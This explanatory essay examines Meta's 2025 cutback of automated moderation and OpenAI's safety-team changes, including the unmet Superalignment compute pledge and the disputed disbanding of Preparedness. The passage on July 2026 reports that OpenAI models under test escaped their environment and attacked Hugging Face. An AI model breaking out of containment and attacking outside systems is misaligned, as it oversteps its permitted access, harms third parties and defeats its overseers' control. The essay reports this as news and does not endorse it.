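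Meta said it cut back automated detection because the detection removed too many innocent posts. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024, not counting large-scale spam, and estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals might be mistakes.

Critics of automated moderation had long made the same complaint. The digital rights group EFF (2025) welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had "caused all sorts of mistakes", and cited reports from that week that some of these mistakes had suppressed LGBTQ+ content.

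### Fewer mistakes, more misses

Suppose one of Meta's classifiers checks 10,000 posts, of which 200 break the rules. These invented figures show what might happen if Meta removed every post that scored above one of three thresholds.

| Threshold | Violations removed | Harmless posts removed | Share of removals that are wrong | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 160 | 40 | 20% | 40 |
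| 0.8 | 120 | 12 | 9% | 80 |
| 0.95 | 60 | 2 | 3% | 140 |

Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 spares 28 harmless posts and lets through 40 more violations. That is worth doing only if removing a harmless post is at least 1.4 times as bad as missing a violation. This may well be true when the violation is a crude insult, but hardly when it is a credible death threat, so a company has good reason to set different thresholds for different violations.

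If Meta switches the classifier off, all 200 violations stay up until somebody reports them. Users will report some, but only after seeing them, and members of a group who enjoy the insults are unlikely to do so. The only way to reduce both kinds of error is to improve the classifier, which Meta said it was also doing.

The Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, published in April 2025, gives an example of each error. Meta funds the Board, but the Board can overrule Meta's decisions on individual posts. Meta had removed a drag artist's video over a supposed slur that the artist was using to describe themself, which the rules allow. It had also left up a dehumanising comment about people with Down syndrome.

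### What Meta has reported since

Meta said it halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of the first quarter of 2025. It had switched off the automated systems that made too many mistakes while it worked on them, raised the thresholds of others, and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75% "on a weekly basis".

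Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures for precision, the share of removals that were correct. Precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gave figures of about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram by the middle of 2026.

The 75% reduction in mistakes looks less impressive beside the precision figures. Before the cutback, one or two removals in ten were mistakes, and in late 2025 about one in ten still were. If the share fell from 20% to 10%, that alone would halve the number of mistakes, so Meta must also have removed half as many posts to reach 75%. If the share was 10% all along, Meta must have removed 75% fewer posts. This calculation is rough because the 75% covers the United States, while the precision figures are global. But it supports the argument by SMEX,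 a digital rights organisation, that the improvement was partly "a byproduct of reduced proactive enforcement".

Meta's removal counts suggest the same. Automatic removals fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. These totals presumably cover only the areas where Meta cut back, since they are too small to include everything it removes. User reports rose from 3 million to 3.5 million. Some of the 17.8 million posts that Meta no longer removed automatically must have been harmless, and the looser rules now allowed others, but the increase in user reports was clearly too small to cover the rest.

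Meta cites prevalence, the share of content views that are of rule-breaking content, as evidence that the cutback did little harm. It said that prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation. Violent and graphic content on Facebook was an exception. The table gives its prevalence in the quarterly reports, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and the latest enforcement report.

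| Quarter | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | Higher (no figure in the summary) | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
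| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | "Real world events" |

On these figures, violent content's share of views roughly tripled, from six or seven in every 10,000 to about 20. Nobody outside Meta can tell how much of that is due to the cutback, because the company also changed how it labels the samples. But Meta attributed the rise in the second quarter of 2025 to its own effort to reduce mistakes, and it had no obvious reason to invent that explanation. The share fell at the end of that year after Meta adjusted its automated detection, which also suggests that detection makes a real difference to what people see.

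The prevalence of bullying on Facebook changed much less. It rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. It rose again in the third quarter, largely because of the new labelling, and Meta has reported no notable change since. Even after the first rise, prevalence was about half the 0.14–0.15% in Meta's first published measurement, which the Irish Examiner's *Facebook lifts the lid on more data amid pressure for greater transparency* covered in 2021.

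### How these figures can miss harm

Meta measures prevalence by having a sample of the content people saw labelled. Facebook (2019) compared this to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. The method is better than counting removals because the sample includes harmful posts that the company's systems missed. Facebook (2021) called prevalence its most important metric for that reason.

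Meta measures precision on a separate sample, drawn from posts it removed. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers check whether each post broke the rules, and that a third person may settle disagreements between two reviewers. This measures wrongful removals but not harmful posts that Meta missed.

Prevalence does include harm that Meta misses, but only if Meta's current rules forbid it. When Meta permits an insult that it used to ban, the insult stays on the site but no longer counts toward the figure. Meta told WIRED that the prevalence of hate speech was stable throughout 2025, Ynetnews reported. Since the company had narrowed its definition of hate speech that January, people could have seen more of what it used to call hate speech without any change in the figure.

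The bullying figure is narrower still. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, it includes only cases that a reviewer can recognise without a deeper understanding of the context. It therefore excludes a cruel joke that only one school class would understand.

Prevalence also averages over all users' views of content, so a gory video that a million people watch affects the figure far more than a threat that only its target and a few others read. Abuse of a small group can therefore multiply without visibly changing the average.

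Finally, outsiders can't check the labels. In 2019 the company gave academics confidential details of its methods so they could assess its metrics, as described in Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019). That review long predates the cutback, and Meta has since retrained its reviewers and begun using AI tools to help measure prevalence. Both changes may make the figures more accurate, but they also make the 2026 figures hard to compare with those from 2024.

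### Counts by outside groups

Campaign groups have tried to measure the effects, mostly by counting abusive comments on politicians' Facebook pages. For *Nearly Five-Fold Increase in Antisemitic Harassment on Facebook* (2025), ADL, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, collected 337,763 comments on the pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress. It found that, starting in early February 2025, antisemitic comments rose from 6.5 a day to almost 30. But the total number of comments rose eightfold, and the antisemitic proportion stayed roughly constant.

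ADL took the constant proportion as a sign that Meta was moderating everything less. A simpler explanation is that the pages got busier and the abuse grew with them. In their *Letter to Meta* (2025), Senators Lujan, Rosen and Heinrich later cited a nearly fivefold increase in antisemitic behavior "on Meta's platforms", apparently extending ADL's count from 30 Facebook pages to all of Facebook and Instagram.

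The largest study is *Safety Off*, published by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in June 2026. It used AI models to classify nearly 8 million comments directed at 100 members of the House of Representatives, half from each party, in the six months before and after the change. The first three columns come from Ynetnews' account of the study, and the last column adjusts for the increase in comments.

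| Type of comment | Before | After | Increase in number | Increase per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2 times | 1.7 times |
| Hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | 4.3 times | 1.7 times |
| Bullying | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5 times | None |
| All comments | 2.2 million | 5.6 million | 2.5 times | |

The number of threats matters most to the person who receives them, but the rate per comment is a better test of Meta's detection, because a busier page will attract more threats even if the filters haven't changed. Per comment, threats and hate increased by much less than the headlines suggested, and bullying did not increase.

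The cutback may not have caused the whole increase. Meta had also started recommending political posts more, which may have brought angrier strangers to the lawmakers' pages, and a new president had taken office. Comparing these pages with the same politicians' pages on another platform would have helped to separate these causes. The group is also campaigning for Meta to restore its old enforcement, in *Meta must stop enabling violent threats & abuse*, so it has a stake in the result.

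Meta questioned the study's conclusions and said it needed to review the research in detail. Yet many of the comments the study highlighted reportedly disappeared shortly before publication. If Meta removed them, they probably broke rules still in force, and neither its classifiers nor user reports had led to their removal sooner.

User reports have to work well to replace automated searches. ADL tested them on Instagram in early 2026 by reporting 253 pieces of hateful and extremist content. Instagram left up 93% of them and in 20 cases said it lacked the capacity to review the report, according to The Forward's *Moderation cuts leave most extremist, antisemitic content on Instagram unchecked, ADL finds*. In an ADL test published in September 2024, before the cutback, Meta had acted on none of the antisemitic content that testers reported as ordinary users, so the 2026 result doesn't prove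 that the cutback made reporting worse. But Meta shifted more of the work to a system that was already performing badly.

### The Oversight Board's response

Meta didn't consult the Oversight Board before the January announcement, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant' risks*. Tech Policy Press' *How Meta Turned Its Back on Human Rights* criticised the Board for at first welcoming the "renewed push for free speech".

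By April the Board was more critical. It said that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and had not disclosed whether it had first assessed their effect on human rights. The Board made 17 recommendations and also asked Meta to examine whether less automated detection would do more damage in some countries than others, especially those with armed conflicts. Users there may be in more danger when Meta misses a call to violence, and less able to report it.

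Meta's (2025) human rights report for 2024 expressly leaves out the January changes. The omission is defensible because the changes came a week after the year ended, but it left the Board's question unanswered. Meta did ask the Board for advice before extending Community Notes to other countries. In March 2026, the Board replied in *Board Provides Country-Level Factors to Guide Community Notes Rollout* that notes could improve online discussion but that Meta should withhold them in some places, such as countries with repressive governments.

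### Why January 2025?

Meta made its announcement two weeks before Donald Trump's second inauguration, and many people concluded that it wanted to please the new government. *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking* (Ortutay, 2025) reports that Zuckerberg named "recent elections" as a catalyst. *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (Reuters, 2025) describes him as working that year "to mend fences". Fox News had the story first, Singman (2025) reported, and Meta's head of global affairs gave an exclusive interview to *Fox & Friends* that morning.

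Parts of the package also had little to do with mistaken removals. Meta said it would move its trust and safety staff to Texas. In *Let's fact-check Mark Zuckerberg's fact-checking announcement*, Mantzarlis (2025) suspected that this was "a sleight of hand" if most of its moderators already worked there. A company worried only about classifier errors could have raised its thresholds without rewriting its rules on insults to gay and transgender people. Meta also at first reported its progress on reducing mistakes only for the United States, although 95% of its users live elsewhere.

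Meta's stated reason could still be true. Zuckerberg had given a speech in favour of free expression about five years earlier, so the position wasn't new. After the inauguration, Meta also kept working on mistakes and published a measure of them, which still shows that one removal in ten is wrong. The company would have had less reason to do either if the announcement had been purely for show.

The performance reading is therefore true but incomplete. Meta said its systems made many mistakes, and the later precision figures and EFF's criticism make that credible. The priority reading is also true, because Meta openly decided to use less automated detection for lesser violations. The political explanation is a version of the reputation reading in which the company is concerned with its standing with the government, and there is good evidence that this concern influenced the timing and presentation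 of the cutback.

The figures published since then can't show how much the election influenced the decision. Raising a threshold reduces mistakes by the same amount whether an executive does it to protect users' speech or to please a president, so the later data are about equally likely under either motive. It would help more to know when Meta first learned that one or two removals in ten were wrong. If its executives had known for years, the election would better explain why they acted in January 2025. If they found out only in December 2024, Meta's stated reason would be much more credible. Meta has published an estimate for that December but hasn't said how long it had known about the problem.

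## OpenAI's Superalignment team and its promised computing power, 2023 to 2024

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the team's research problem. It dissolved the team less than a year later, amid reports that the team had never received most of that computing power.

### The promise

OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), gave the team the task of making AI systems follow human intent even when those systems are much smarter than people. OpenAI warned that such systems could cause human extinction and might arrive within the decade. Developers train models partly on people's judgments of the models' answers, and OpenAI expected this method to fail once models did work that people couldn't judge. It aimed to solve the core technical problem in four years.

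OpenAI planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on "vast amounts of compute" to do much of the remaining work. The team would use AI systems to help people check other AI systems, and would search models for bad behaviour and for problems in their internal workings. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them. All of this takes computing power, so the promised 20% was central to the plan.

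A stated share of computing power is also a stronger signal than a team's name. A company can name a team with little effort, but a chip running an alignment experiment can't train the next product at the same time. Keeping the promise is therefore a credible signal, because a company that only wants to look careful gets little in return for giving up the chip. A fixed share also protects researchers when chips are scarce and every team is asking for more.

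The promise was easy to make, however. The announcement was also a job advertisement, so OpenAI could gain goodwill and applications straight away, while it had to provide the chips only over four years. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported that Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, told his followers that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

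### Twenty per cent of what?

OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It didn't say how much it had secured, how it would spread the 20% over the four years, or who would check.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a source who said that nobody ever told the Superalignment team how to calculate its share. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1 or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Applied to the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023, these versions would have given the team very different amounts of computing power.

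| Version of the promise | Years 1 to 3, per year | Year 4 | Total | Due after ten months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 80 | about 17 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 20 | about 4 |
| 1% a year, then the rest | 1 | 17 | 20 | about 1 |

The last column matters because OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months.

The promise also covered only the computing power secured by July 2023, and OpenAI kept acquiring more. If its capacity doubled every year, it would have 1,500 units over the four years, of which 20 units is about 1% and 80 units about 5%. Some readers must have expected far more, because the South China Morning Post reported that the project would take a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, which in this example would be 300 units.

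Interpreting the promise as leaving most of the computing power until the fourth year fits OpenAI's plan fairly well, even though it sounds like an excuse. The company meant to build the automated researcher first and then use a lot of computing power to run it.

### Ten months of work

In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a less powerful AI model controlled a more powerful one. The weaker model stood in for people, who would one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

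By then Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, was one of the team's leaders in name only. He was on the board that fired Altman in November 2023, and he delivered the news. When the staff rebelled, he said he regretted the firing, and he lost his board seat after Altman returned. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever never came back to work or helped direct the team after that.

Sutskever and Leike both left in mid-May 2024. On May 17 Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute". *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name Again* (Palazzolo) reports that he also complained that the team had too little say over the company's work. In his parting message, he still told the staff they could change OpenAI's culture and added, "I am counting on you" (Goldman, 2024).

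OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI's safety work had to keep rising "to match the stakes of each new model". They put more weight on closely testing the models OpenAI was building than on working out in theory how to make far more powerful ones safe. According to Kahn, they neither admitted nor denied that the team had lacked chips.

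Their argument is the closest OpenAI came to a performance reading, since it implies that the team's kind of research was less useful than testing. The view is reasonable, but it describes the team's plan poorly, because the 2023 announcement had said that researchers could study many of the problems "empirically" on existing models, and the December paper reported experiments. The real disagreement was over how many resources to devote now to research on systems that didn't exist yet.

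Later that month OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee, with Altman among its leaders. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees by dismantling the old one*, says the committee has the same task as the dissolved team. That is too generous, because a committee can review safety decisions but can't take over the experiments of 25 researchers.

### The missing computing power

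Half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Kahn that the team never received close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set each team's regular allocation in a quarterly budget. Researchers who needed more between budgets could ask for "flex" compute, but the company's leaders routinely rejected Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

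All six sources were anonymous. They probably talked to one another and shared some grievances, so their accounts are weaker evidence than six independent ones would be. But they gave details that OpenAI could easily have contradicted if they were wrong, such as who delivered the refusals, and Leike had made the same basic complaint under his own name.

Even if Kahn's report is accurate, it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise. The sources compared the team's allocation with the full 20%, and only the most generous version in the table would have required nearly that much within ten months. Kahn doesn't report how much the team got. The rejected requests are better evidence, because they show that the team had a use for more chips at the time. One source said the shortage delayed the team's more ambitious ideas.

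It would help to know how often OpenAI turned down other teams. If it refused product teams just as often, it may have been rationing computing power as usual. That wouldn't be much of an excuse, though, because a reserved share only matters when there isn't enough for everyone.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's chip shortage began. Five said it got worse after the boardroom fight, and that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to secure chips. If they are right, a public commitment depended on one executive's standing with his colleagues. Another source said the team had been short of chips from its first days, which would mean that OpenAI announced the 20% without arranging to supply it.

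### How the promise grew vaguer

In July 2024 five members of the US Senate (2024) wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to devote 20% of "its computing resources" to AI safety research. Their wording was broader than the pledge itself, which covered only computing power secured by July 2023 and was for work on the safety of superintelligence.

OpenAI's answer was just as imprecise. NDTV reported that the company said it would keep its promise to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years. Altman then posted that the company was committed to giving at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company".

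OpenAI had some basis for saying that the computing power was never meant for one team. Its announcement called Superalignment the company's "chief basic research bet" but said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. The announcement doesn't support Altman's wider claim, though, because the promise was for superintelligence alignment, and OpenAI described the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on making products like ChatGPT safe. If OpenAI can count that existing work toward the 20%, it could keep the promise without giving superintelligence research any more computing power.

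OpenAI gave another 20% figure in 2026, when it expanded its monitoring of advanced models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that this was 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. This figure is clearer than the one from 2023 because OpenAI said what it was a percentage of. But OpenAI didn't disclose what share of its total computing power was used to run those models, so outsiders still can't tell how much computing power the monitoring used.

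### The contracts that kept staff quiet

Kahn had to rely on anonymous sources partly because OpenAI's exit agreements forbade former employees to criticise the company or even mention the ban. Anyone who broke the agreement could lose their vested equity, the stake in OpenAI they had already earned. The company told employees they would also lose it if they refused to sign.

With such terms in place, outsiders could learn very little from former employees' silence. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a company neglects safety. Suppose also that, without the terms, the chance that at least one former employee complains publicly is 80% if the company neglects safety and 10% if it doesn't. If nobody complains, the chance of neglect falls to about 18%. If the terms cut those chances of a complaint to 20% and 2%, silence lowers the chance of neglect only to about 45%. These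 numbers are invented, but any contract that frightens most critics into silence will have a similar effect.

After Vox reported the terms in May 2024, Altman said he hadn't known about the equity provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, he later said the company had removed the clauses in May. OpenAI also told the senators that it wouldn't enforce the old agreements, except where both sides had promised not to disparage each other.

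The senators had also asked about a subtler way OpenAI could have punished critics, by excluding them from tender offers. Employees of a private company can often sell their shares only in these sales, which the company arranges. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled vested equity, which didn't answer the question. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, wrote to Altman separately about the company's secrecy agreements.

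### What the resignations cost

The contracts that silenced most departing employees make the few who spoke more believable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher from another team, quit in April 2024 and told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". Under the terms Kahn describes, a departing employee who said this had either refused to sign and expected to forfeit their equity, or had signed and was risking it. Altman's later assurance that OpenAI had never taken back any equity doesn't make Kokotajlo's statement less credible, because its credibility depends on what he stood to lose when he spoke.

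Leike also criticised OpenAI before it changed the terms, and he gave up the joint leadership of what was supposed to be one of its most important projects. But he soon joined Anthropic, as Longterm Wiki notes, to continue his alignment research. A prominent researcher with good offers elsewhere loses less by resigning than most people would. His new job also gave him an interest in OpenAI's reputation, but he had made his complaint before he took it.

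Sutskever's departure is much weaker evidence about safety. He had tried and failed to remove the chief executive, and few people could stay long after that, whatever they thought about alignment. Leaving also didn't cost him his fortune, since in 2026 he put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

More researchers left over the summer. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) in August that about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at every kind of task) were still at OpenAI. Those who had left included John Schulman, the cofounder who had taken over Leike's responsibilities in May. This is one former employee's count, and it doesn't show why each person left. But if nearly half the people doing the research had left, OpenAI could hardly continue it at full strength in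 other teams.

### What the 2026 trial added

In spring 2026, several of the people involved testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, a co-founder, accused the company of betraying its charitable mission. The judge warned the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", SecurityWeek reported, so the trial probably didn't settle the argument over computing power.

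Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who sits on OpenAI's board and chairs its safety committee, gave the company's best answer to the charge that it neglected safety. He testified that about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety, in teams that built guardrails, assessed dangerous abilities, trained models to follow human values, wrote rules for their behaviour and ran investigations. The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) reports that he also said other teams were now doing some of the research once done by Superalignment and AGI Readiness, two teams that OpenAI had dissolved.

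The 200 and the 25 aren't directly comparable, because most of the teams on Kolter's list deal with the models OpenAI is building or selling, and OpenAI already had people doing that sort of work when it set up Superalignment. Kolter also said only that *some* of the research had continued. He joined the board in August 2024, three months after OpenAI dissolved the team, so he wasn't there when the team was asking for chips.

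Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, said the company had disbanded safety teams and offered their members other jobs, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Her account supports OpenAI's claim that it moved people rather than pushing them out. But researchers who have to choose between a different job and leaving may not be able to continue their research.

Murati's testimony is more damaging, although it concerns a different safety body. In a deposition, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no. Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, notes that Murati now runs another AI company, which gives her a reason to want OpenAI to look bad. But lying under oath would be a crime, so her statement is worth more than an anonymous quotation. If she is right,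 outsiders should be slower to accept Altman's unsupported assurances, including the one about the 20%.

A jury rejected Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Musk had not claimed in the suit that OpenAI had given its Superalignment team less than it had promised.

### Reassigned or downgraded?

The dissolution has an innocent explanation. Both leaders had left, one of them after a failed attempt to fire the chief executive, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff into teams that did related work, as companies often do. Campbell's and Kolter's testimony is consistent with this explanation, as is the company's stated preference for testing the models it was building. If OpenAI had only closed the team that week, outsiders would have had little reason to change their minds about its commitment to safety.

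This explanation doesn't fit the order of events. OpenAI was turning down the team's requests for chips while the team still existed, and at least one source said it had done so from the start. Leike's departure can't have caused a shortage that he gave as a reason for leaving. The innocent explanation also doesn't account for the people who risked their own money to say they had stopped trusting the company's leaders.

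OpenAI's priorities therefore explain more of what happened, at least for research on superintelligence. OpenAI gave that work less computing power than most people thought it had promised, and after the resignations Altman and Brockman publicly argued for a different emphasis. They may have been right about where the chips would do the most good, but OpenAI could have announced the change before Leike did.

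This is weaker evidence about OpenAI's safety work as a whole, since a company can neglect research on future systems and still be careful with present ones. The original promise covers four years, ending in July 2027. Outsiders could judge it much better if OpenAI published how much computing power it had secured by July 5, 2023, and how much it has used for superintelligence alignment since then.

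## OpenAI's later team changes and the dispute over Preparedness, 2024 to 2026

After dissolving Superalignment, OpenAI closed two smaller teams, AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment by February 2026. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that it had also disbanded Preparedness, which OpenAI denied. The teams did different work, and one of the closures followed a resignation that seems to have been friendly, so these events don't necessarily amount to one long retreat from safety.

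### AGI Readiness, 2024

Miles Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team and advised the company's executives and board on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence. Teams under him had started OpenAI's external testing programme and produced its first system cards. He resigned in October 2024, after more than six years at the company.

In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that he was leaving because he wanted to publish more freely than OpenAI's review rules allowed and to be less biased about the industry, and because he had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, but added that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree, and that a company that is unready now can still be ready in time. He recommended OpenAI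 as a place to work.

The Obsolete Newsletter, a Substack about AI and capitalism, treated Brundage's farewell message with suspicion. OpenAI was reportedly trying to become a for-profit company at the time, and the newsletter quoted a commenter who inferred that Brundage had finished giving advice because nobody was listening. It also suggested that he might have softened his criticism to avoid scaring other safety-minded people away from the company. That is possible, but an outsider who reasons this way can't learn anything from a farewell message, because they would dismiss any praise as tact and still treat complaints as evidence of neglect. By Altman's account, OpenAI had dropped its ban on criticism by former staff five months earlier, so Brundage's mild tone is weak evidence in the company's favour.

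OpenAI moved the AGI Readiness team's economists under its new chief economist and split the remaining members among other teams. Brundage's departure explains why the team needed a new leader, but not why OpenAI closed it instead of appointing one. The closure is therefore modest evidence that this kind of advice had become a lower priority.

### Mission Alignment and the trouble with names

Some of Brundage's projects went to Mission Alignment, a new team under Josh Achiam. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist". According to Platformer, the team's purpose was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

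Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, described the team rather differently, as one that worked to make AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". That sounds like technical alignment, meaning research on getting models to do what people intend. Other OpenAI staff did that research, and some were still doing it months after Mission Alignment closed. Ropek seems to have applied a description of the technical work to a team with a similar name, though he attributed the phrase to OpenAI, so the company's own wording may have caused the confusion.

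If OpenAI had closed its technical alignment research, it would have stopped trying to solve a problem that it says could end in disaster. Moving seven people who promoted the company's mission was a much smaller change, which a careful company might easily have made. Outsiders can also be wrongly reassured, since a company can keep a team's name while moving its staff and duties elsewhere. They need to know what a team did and who does that work now before they draw conclusions from its name.

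The AGI Readiness projects are a better reason for concern. Any projects that Brundage handed to Achiam had to move again about 16 months later, and by August 2026 Achiam had left OpenAI too. Projects can survive two such moves, but outsiders can't check whether these did.

### Preparedness before 2026

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in late 2023 to work out whether its models could help cause a catastrophe and to reduce that risk. The team's work came under OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. According to the newsletter Obsolete in April 2025, the framework covered hacking, persuasion, models that act on their own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

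The team changed leaders often, and OpenAI didn't announce the first two changes publicly.

| Head of Preparedness | Left the role | Next job at OpenAI | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | July 2024 | Research on AI reasoning | Press report |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | About March 2025 | Intern on a healthcare team | His LinkedIn post, weeks later |
| Dylan Scandinaro | July 2026 | Work on AI that improves itself | Press reports |

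Candela apparently chose to move. He wrote that he had grown disconnected from hands-on work after years as a manager. A former senior employee found Mądry's move more worrying, telling Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". The employee was anonymous, and others might have judged Mądry's influence differently.

When Obsolete asked about Candela in April 2025, a spokesperson said OpenAI had already distributed its preparedness work across several teams, working on areas such as capabilities, evaluations and safety measures. The company had also put all safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee whose leader changes every year. Sandhini Agarwal, the group's first leader under this system, was responsible for deciding which safety measures a model needed.

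OpenAI published a new version of the framework on the day of that report. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, was "overall happy" to see it updated, but he accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it had dropped a promise to test versions of its models given extra training in risky subjects such as bioengineering. Such tests show what a model could do if someone deliberately trained it for harm, so the change narrowed the work regardless of which team did it.

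The 2025 statement makes the news of August 2026 less surprising, because OpenAI had told a journalist 16 months earlier that no single team did all the preparedness work. It also makes the later denial less reassuring, because if the work was already spread across teams, OpenAI could truthfully say the team still existed even though it did only part of the work.

However, OpenAI did not abandon the idea of a central team in 2025. In February 2026 it hired Scandinaro from Anthropic, a direct rival, to run Preparedness, which it would hardly have done if it had already decided to let the team fade away. He held the job for about five months.

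### Safety moves under research

In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. Heidecke's work had included the tests for dangerous abilities that the framework requires. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, noted that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

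Later that month OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. OpenAI denied this on August 18.

| | As first reported | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Does the team still exist? | No | Yes |
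| Who does the work? | Senior staff in existing teams, divided by subject | Research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement |
| Who oversees it? | No single team | Jain, to whom all these leaders report |
| What happened to Scandinaro? | He moved to work on AI self-improvement | He is no longer head of Preparedness |

Engadget wrote in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) that it understood Scandinaro's move to be the only change, and it apologised for its original story. TNW put OpenAI's denial above its article, left the text unchanged, and admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

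The two accounts largely agree, except on whether a team still exists. OpenAI could mostly settle that question by naming the new head of Preparedness, if there is one, and saying how many people work for that person.

It is also unclear when OpenAI divided the work by subject. In 2025 the spokesperson described a division by task, with testing in one place and safety measures in another. If Scandinaro's move was the only change in July 2026, the division by subject must be older, and the Financial Times reported an existing arrangement as a new one. If OpenAI introduced that division in July, it changed more than the leader. OpenAI could also divide the work both ways, since a company can have a biology expert in each of its testing and safety groups.

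Some sources still carry the original version of the story despite the denial. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, was published two days before the denial and states as fact that OpenAI dissolved the team. A reader who finds the claim there, in TNW and in the Financial Times might think that three organisations had confirmed it, but all three accounts probably come from the same reporting.

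### A central team or specialists?

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the restructuring as a way to achieve "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. His defense implies that safety specialists do better work when they work closely with the people building the models.

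The argument has some force. A biologist who works with model developers can hear about a new ability before anyone has written a report on it, and can suggest a fix while it is still easy to make. A separate team may find out late, and busy engineers may not act on its warnings. TNW pointed out that many security organisations have moved their specialists into engineering teams for these reasons.

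A central team is more independent of product managers. Specialists who report to a product's manager may hesitate to delay the product, because that manager also affects their pay and promotion. Members of a separate team with its own head can object at less personal risk. With a central team, regulators and journalists also know whom to ask when something goes wrong.

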